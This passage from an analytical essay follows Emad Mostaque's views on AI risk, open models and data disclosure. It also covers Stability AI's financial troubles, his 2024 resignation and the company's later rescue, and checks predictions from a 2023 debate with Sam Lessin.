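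In December 2024 he gave The Cognitive Revolution much the same reason for signing the pause letter: he had wanted more discussion. He also said he had been frightened by the thought that he was "building technology that will kill everyone". The letter did not require Stability to stop work, because it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the company had none. Mollman noted that Stability was still launching products and seeking investment at a $4 billion valuation. Mostaque gave up little by signing, and a pause would have held back his strongest competitors, but his fear seems to have been sincere, since he still expressed it after leaving the company.

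By then he put the chance of doom, meaning the end of humanity, at 50 per cent. He gave no date or calculation. He described billions of robots connected by an insecure network, military systems taught to treat people as targets, and people misusing large numbers of AI agents. He added that the chance was probably higher without AI, because people were managing badly on their own, but he hardly argued for this. This matters because, if he is right, stopping AI altogether would raise the risk.

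### From a pause to open data

Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution in December 2024 that it was too late for a pause. The world's largest companies had become AI companies, governments were afraid of falling behind, and he expected the incoming American administration to go at full speed.

Labenz suggested limiting how much computing a person or organisation could use for inference in a given time, to keep AI close to human speed. Mostaque compared this to limiting how many people a company may hire. He said anyone who obeyed would lose to a competitor who didn't, and outsiders could not easily see what went on inside an organisation. He thought laws making developers liable for harm would fail for the same reason.

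He asked instead for transparent data wherever AI is used in decisions in a regulated industry, such as medicine. "You are what you eat," he said, arguing that models with different designs perform alike when they learn from the same data, so inspectors should start with the data. By September 2025 he wanted every AI company to disclose its training data, as food companies list their ingredients.

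Disclosure costs money and gives away secrets, so competition discourages it too. But it has an advantage over a limit on computing, because a government can require it for any product sold to its hospitals, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, which is much less than Mostaque wanted. Even with full disclosure, a hospital would still have to test a model on its own cases to learn how it behaves.

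### The Intelligent Internet

Mostaque resigned from Stability in March 2024, as Metz and Bergen (2024) reported in *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*. He then founded Intelligent Internet to build the open models and datasets he had in mind. In December 2024 he described three levels of computing to The Cognitive Revolution. Each person would have an assistant on a device with about 16 gigabytes of memory. A hospital or bank would have 128 or 256 of Nvidia's H100 processors, enough to fine-tune models on its own records. A country would have thousands of them to organise its medical knowledge, culture and laws and keep them up to date.

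By September 2025 he had a plan to pay for this with a digital currency, FoundationCoin. He told The Cognitive Revolution that each country would have a "national champion", a company owned by its citizens, which would earn coins by supplying computing for public uses. Selling the coins would pay for free AI and for supercomputers working on problems such as cancer. He thought this would help people more than owning shares in AI companies would. He calculated that if OpenAI were worth $100 trillion and Americans owned a tenth of it, each would have about $29,000 of stock and receive roughly $1,500 a year in dividends.

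When Labenz asked whether someone who bought a coin could later exchange it for computing, Mostaque did not describe a way to do so. He compared the coin to Bitcoin and said people would trust it because it paid for good works, so its price would depend on others continuing to want it. The scheme also favours countries that are already rich. Mostaque said a national champion with more processors would earn more coins, and an African government with few processors would earn few.

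### Whether good-enough models suffice

In his June 2023 introduction, Labenz credited Mostaque with admitting that open models would trail the best closed ones by a year or more. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in November 2024 and about three months, on average, in October 2025. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best closed models on the market. Mostaque was too pessimistic about the gap, at least for publicly available models.

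He has since been both hopeful and gloomy. In September 2025 he told The Cognitive Revolution that within two years personal devices would run models as good as GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest product. According to the description of an April 2026 interview, Into the Impossible's *AI Insider CEO* (2026), he explains "why open source can't compete with trillion-dollar labs" and believes the most powerful models will never be released. The two positions are compatible, since cheap models can improve every year while the laboratories keep better ones for themselves.

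Whether the gap matters depends on the task. A program that teaches fractions or helps a Malawian farmer work out which form to file is no worse because somebody else has a better one. But if Malawi's government is negotiating a mining contract with a company that has a stronger model, having a model that is good in absolute terms may not help. Mostaque said something similar in the September 2025 interview, when he warned that anyone without access to GPT-6 would "fall behind".

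A model that is good enough in English may not be good enough in Yoruba. In 2024 David Adelani and colleagues tested models on 17 African languages for a benchmark called IrokoBench, and the best open model's score was only 63 per cent of the best closed model's. Models have improved a great deal since, but the result suggests that comparing open and closed models in English understates the gap for many of the people Mostaque most wanted to reach.

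### Whether anyone can slow down

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The delay shows that a leading company can slow down, but the estimate supports Mostaque's view that one company acting alone changes little.

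A joint pause raises a different question, which is whether limits on computing could be coordinated globally. Mostaque asked this himself in December 2024 while rejecting Labenz's idea of such limits, and answered, "Absolutely not." His point about hidden activity is strong for everyday inference, which millions of organisations run on ordinary computers. It is weaker for training the most powerful models, because only a few companies can afford it and it requires data centres too large to hide easily.

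## Paying for open models, and Mostaque's departure

Stability's models cost far less to train than the most powerful ones, but they still needed funding. In the June 2023 debate, Lessin doubted that investors in companies like Stability would often get their money back.

### Lessin's argument

Lessin told The Cognitive Revolution that a new product needs good technology, data and distribution, meaning a way to reach customers. Established companies already have the data and distribution. Designers use Adobe's Photoshop every day and Adobe has their payment details, so when founders told Lessin they were building "the Adobe of AI", he thought Adobe itself would fill that role.

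He also expected AI to make products cheap. If anyone can build an app for almost nothing, an app is worth little, while customers and private data become more valuable. Companies would earn little from models without unique data, because Google and OpenAI were "uneconomic actors". Mostaque agreed, and guessed that the two companies were charging less than it cost to run their models.

Lessin thought that left few opportunities in AI for investors like him, who put a few million dollars into a very young company and hope it soon shows enough promise for a larger investor to pay a higher price. He thought excitement had made even those few too expensive. He allowed that there would be exceptions, but said of Stability's line of work, "No one's making money on open models alone."

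Mostaque asked whether AI was a sustaining or a disruptive innovation, a distinction from the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen. A sustaining innovation improves what established companies already sell, so they usually keep their lead. A disruptive innovation starts out cheaper or simpler, and newcomers use it to serve people the established companies neglect. As it improves, the newcomers take those companies' main customers too.

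Mostaque pointed to Netflix and Spotify, which grew large when the cost of delivering films and music fell towards zero. He expected AI to cut the cost of making them in the same way. Lessin thought Pixar would make more films, because it would still own its characters and distribution. He said that AI, unlike the internet, had not caught many companies unprepared.

Mostaque's better examples were tutoring and therapy, where a newcomer has no strong rival. Lessin replied that technologists had been trying to change schools and hospitals for years, and that regulation and teachers' unions would remain.

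### Mostaque's plan to make money

Mostaque conceded that the popular apps built on Stable Diffusion had faded because they were features rather than products. He agreed that data and distribution were essential, and that AI was a sustaining innovation for many industries. When he argued that the first companies to offer AI companions would have an advantage, Lessin said that being first had generally been a bad reason to invest. Mostaque then said he meant the first well-run company.

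Mostaque planned for Stability to fund open research, turn the best results into a standard series of models, and improve them with licensed and national data. Cloud companies and consultants would sell the models to businesses and governments, and Stability would take a share of the revenue.

Suppose a hospital wants a model that can summarise patient records but won't send the records to OpenAI. A consulting firm could install Stability's model on the hospital's computers, fine-tune it on the records and charge for the work. But if the weights are free for commercial use, the firm can download them and keep the whole fee. Stability can charge only for something the free download lacks, such as better data, technical help or legal permission to use the model in a business.

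In December 2023, Stability began charging for commercial use of its models, with subscriptions starting at $20 a month. Lessin had told Mostaque that a consulting business of this kind could probably work but would be very difficult.

### The accusations of June 2023

Stability was already using up its money before the debate. Semafor's *Stability AI is on shaky ground as it burns through cash* reported that the company had spent a significant part of the $100 million it raised in 2022, and that two investors were having second thoughts about a new funding round that would value the company at $4 billion.

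On 4 June 2023 Forbes accused Mostaque of exaggerating his own record and the company's. PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023) compares the accusations with his written reply:

| Subject | Accusation in Forbes | Mostaque's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford degrees | He claimed a master's degree that he did not have | He missed his graduation, so he technically had neither degree, and had paid £60 to receive both by post |
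| Amazon | He claimed an 80 per cent discount on computing, but a Stability spokesperson said there was no special deal | The companies had a "strategic business alliance", and Amazon had built a rare cluster for Stability |
| International bodies | He listed UNESCO, the OECD, the World Health Organization and the World Bank as partners, but three had no record of a partnership and UNESCO knew only of an early COVID-19 project | No reply |
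| Midjourney | He told investors that Stability had helped create it, but its founder recalled only a very small donation | The two had discussed creating it together, and his documents called it independent |

Björn Ommer, who led the Munich research behind Stable Diffusion, also told Forbes that Stability "jumped on this wagon only later on". The evidence in the Getty case supports his claim as far as the method is concerned.

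Mostaque's silence about the international bodies is the hardest to excuse, because he had named them to people deciding whether to invest. He was more open about late pay. IQ.wiki's *Emad Mostaque* quotes him acknowledging "some instances of delayed payments" to employees, which he said the company had resolved. He also acknowledged late payments to Amazon and said they had been resolved. But by October 2023 the company was again planning not to pay Amazon, this time $7 million for August, according to an internal forecast quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS*.

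### The conflict with investors

Coatue, a New York hedge fund, and the venture capital firm Lightspeed had led the $101 million investment in September 2022. The deal valued Stability at $1 billion, compared with about $12 million for a typical start-up raising its first large sum at the time. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024) report in *Inside the $1 billion love affair* that Coatue had offered terms within ten days of its first email to Mostaque.

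The relationship soured within months, and by the end of January 2023 Sri Viswanath, the Coatue partner on Stability's board, was telling the company to find a new chief executive. Former employees said the company had no clear strategy and that people switched projects from day to day. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that a fixed business strategy would have been "weird" for such a young research company, and that he had chosen some leaders badly.

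Stability spent much of 2023 looking for another large investment and failed to get one. Lightspeed told the company it was surprised by how little cash was left and that some recent figures did not match earlier ones. In early October Coatue gave up its board seat because Intel was investing in Stability and Coatue owned a large stake in AMD, a rival chipmaker. On 24 October Coatue wrote to Stability's leaders to demand that Mostaque resign and the company negotiate a sale. Coatue could not force him out because he controlled most of the votes.

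*Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (Bergen and Metz, 2023) reported that Stability was spending roughly $8 million a month on bills and payroll at about that time. Mostaque put its revenue at $1.2 million for August and expected $3 million for November. For all of 2023, the company forecast $153 million in costs and $11 million in revenue. Computing accounted for $99 million of the costs, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*. Intel had reportedly provided only $20 million of an announced $50 million.

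Senior people were leaving too. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the audio team, resigned in November 2023 because he objected to training on copyrighted work without permission. SiliconANGLE's *Emad Mostaque resigns as CEO of troubled generative AI startup Stability AI* (2024) reports that the vice-presidents for product, engineering, research and applied machine learning also left within a year. In March 2024 Forbes reported that Robin Rombach and two other researchers behind Stable Diffusion were leaving. A few days later, on 22 March, Stability announced Mostaque's resignation.

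The company's finances for that quarter came out in May. It had revenue of less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million, and owed close to $100 million to cloud companies and others, according to Reuters' *Stability AI discusses sale amid cash crunch, The Information reports*. The loss was more than six times revenue, so Stability spent more than $7 for every $1 it brought in.

In December 2024 Mostaque told The Cognitive Revolution that Stability had reached annual revenue in the tens of millions and "was getting towards profitability". Revenue of less than $5 million a quarter is less than $20 million a year, so the first claim is generous, and the second is hard to reconcile with a loss six times revenue. Revenue that quarter also averaged less than $1.7 million a month, well short of the $3 million he had expected for November.

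### Why he left

Mostaque explained his resignation as a matter of principle. He wrote that "you can't beat centralized AI with more centralized AI". He also said that AI needed more distributed governance and, as The Decoder's *Stability AI CEO Emad Mostaque steps down to focus on decentralized AI* reports, that his shares gave him too much power over Stability. He was more personal with Mathews and Garfinkle, telling them that nobody warns you how hard it is to be a chief executive and that others would be better at growing the business.

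The press accounts stress the investors, the departures and the money, but they are compatible with Mostaque's statement that the decision was his. Mostaque held most of the votes, so he could keep his job for as long as he liked, but he couldn't make anyone lend Stability money or stay to work there. Such pressure can make someone resign even when nobody can dismiss them.

His point about power is less convincing as a reason for leaving. He had held the same views about centralised AI while running the company, and his control came from his shares, which he kept when he resigned. He could have given some of his votes to employees or users and stayed. He probably did believe in distributed AI, since he founded Intelligent Internet straight afterwards, but that belief explains his next project better than it explains why he left when he did.

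By December 2024 Mostaque was giving more commercial reasons. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been unable to expand Stability's work on large language models because "there's no business model for that". Google and Apple would give AI away, and Google was already selling a good model for 7 cents per million tokens. He had also been unsure whether Stability was supposed to build AGI and compete with DeepMind and OpenAI. He said it could have concentrated on media, which would have cost much less.

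This fits the reporting. A company that can't decide whether it is competing with Google will hire too many people and rent too many processors, and employees had complained about that lack of direction. It also means Mostaque had come to agree with much of Lessin's argument about language models.

One part of his account conflicts with the reporting. He told Labenz that he chose not to raise another very large sum because he could not see a lasting business. Mathews and Garfinkle found that Stability had met several investment firms and none would pay the asking price, though Mostaque denies that formal talks about a valuation took place. He may have had doubts about raising the money, but he doesn't seem to have been able to raise it.

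He also said that no researcher had left for a competitor in his time there. Rombach and his colleagues, who had made Stable Diffusion, started their own company rather than join an existing competitor. Mostaque described the company, Black Forest Labs, as a spin-out, but in August 2024 it released an image model that competed directly with Stability's. It published the weights of some versions but kept the best one closed and sold access to it. With this approach it attracted investors, who valued it at $3.25 billion in December 2025.

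### The company since 2024

In June 2024 a group led by Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, effectively took over Stability. Prem Akkaraju, who had run the film effects company Weta Digital, became chief executive. The group invested about $80 million, according to Reuters' *Cash-strapped Stability AI raises $80 million with new CEO and board*. SiliconANGLE (2024), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that suppliers agreed to forgive more than $100 million of debt and to cancel $300 million of future commitments. By these figures, the suppliers gave up more in unpaid bills than the group invested, and in effect paid for part of the models that Stability had given away.

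Coatue and Lightspeed both invested again. By December 2024, Akkaraju was saying that the company had no debt and "triple digit growth", though he would not disclose its revenue to Hays (2024), in *Stability AI’s new CEO, hired six months ago, says business growing*. High percentage growth is easier to achieve from a low starting point, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Stability was making money.

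In August 2026 Stability AI (2026) announced a further $76 million in funding, bringing the total under Akkaraju to $232 million. The new investors included the games company Electronic Arts and the three largest music companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. Thomas Laffont, a co-founder of Coatue, joined the board less than three years after his firm demanded a sale.

The company now makes tools for professionals in music, games and film. This fits Lessin's view that the value in entertainment lay with whoever owned the songs, characters and audiences, since such owners now hold part of Stability. Early investors have not obviously done well. One told Mathews and Garfinkle in March 2024, "It's definitely not gonna make me rich," and the rescue that followed probably shrank existing stakes.

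Still, Stability has survived, as Labenz expected. Its business resembles Mostaque's plan from the debate, with licensed data, paid services and partners who bring the customers. The partners are entertainment companies, though, not the governments he hoped to serve.

Stability still publishes weights. Shortly before the August 2026 investment, it released Stable Audio 3.0, a family of open-weight music models trained entirely on licensed data. Since 2024 it has generally let small businesses use its open models for free and charged larger ones for a licence. This deals with the problem of the consultant who downloads a model and keeps the fee. The arrangement depends on large companies obeying the licence, but they have more to lose from a lawsuit than a hobbyist does.

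The company counts more than 350 million downloads of Stable Diffusion models. A former employee quoted by OSnews said that Stability may not have profited from its models, but "the broader ecosystem benefitted in a huge, huge way". Lessin was speaking for shareholders, for whom that outcome is bad even though it is good for the public.

### Three predictions from the episode

Lessin expected Meta to keep releasing its models because it earns its money from advertising and gains from cheap AI everywhere. Mostaque doubted this, noting that Meta had moved to non-commercial licences. Lessin looked right within five weeks, when Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses, and it kept publishing weights through Llama 4 in April 2025. Mostaque's doubts began to look better in April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI laboratory, without releasing the weights.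 Lessin was wrong that fewer companies would support open models, mainly because he did not foresee how many Chinese companies would publish theirs.

Lessin's example of a business that AI would disrupt, Stack Overflow, was excellent. Programmers posted fewer than 4,000 questions there in December 2025, compared with tens of thousands a month at the time of the debate. The company that owns the site has done better than the site itself, partly by licensing its old answers to AI developers, which supports his point about the value of data.

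Mostaque's choice, outsourced office work, is harder to judge. Shares in Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres worldwide, lost more than half their value between the debate and the end of 2025, but the company still employed hundreds of thousands of people. Mostaque also thought some software companies were at risk if their customers could switch easily. Lessin was confident that AI would strengthen large public companies, but investors have since become less sure. In a January 2026 headline, Reuters blamed an "AI-driven selloff" for a 17-month low in the shares of SAP, Europe's largest software company. SAP's customers find it very hard to leave, so if investors are right, the danger extends beyond the companies Mostaque had in mind. However, the fall in SAP's shares reflected investors' fears, and the company had not lost its customers.

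The last of the three was whether any AI leader could keep very high gross margins for a few years. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, and established software companies often keep more than 70 per cent. Both men thought a good model alone would not be enough to sustain such margins. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early 2026 that OpenAI's margin was about 33 per cent in 2025 and Anthropic's about 40 per cent. On those figures the two men were right, although margins can rise as models become cheaper to run.

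Investors still made a great deal of money despite low margins. Fortune reported in 2026 that Sound Ventures, which had also joined the rescue of Stability, had turned $435 million into a stake in Anthropic worth $7 billion, about 16 times as much. At the time of the debate, Anthropic was two years old and had neither Google's customers nor Meta's data. Lessin had allowed for exceptions, but this one was large enough to matter more to an investor than all the start-ups Lessin was right to avoid.
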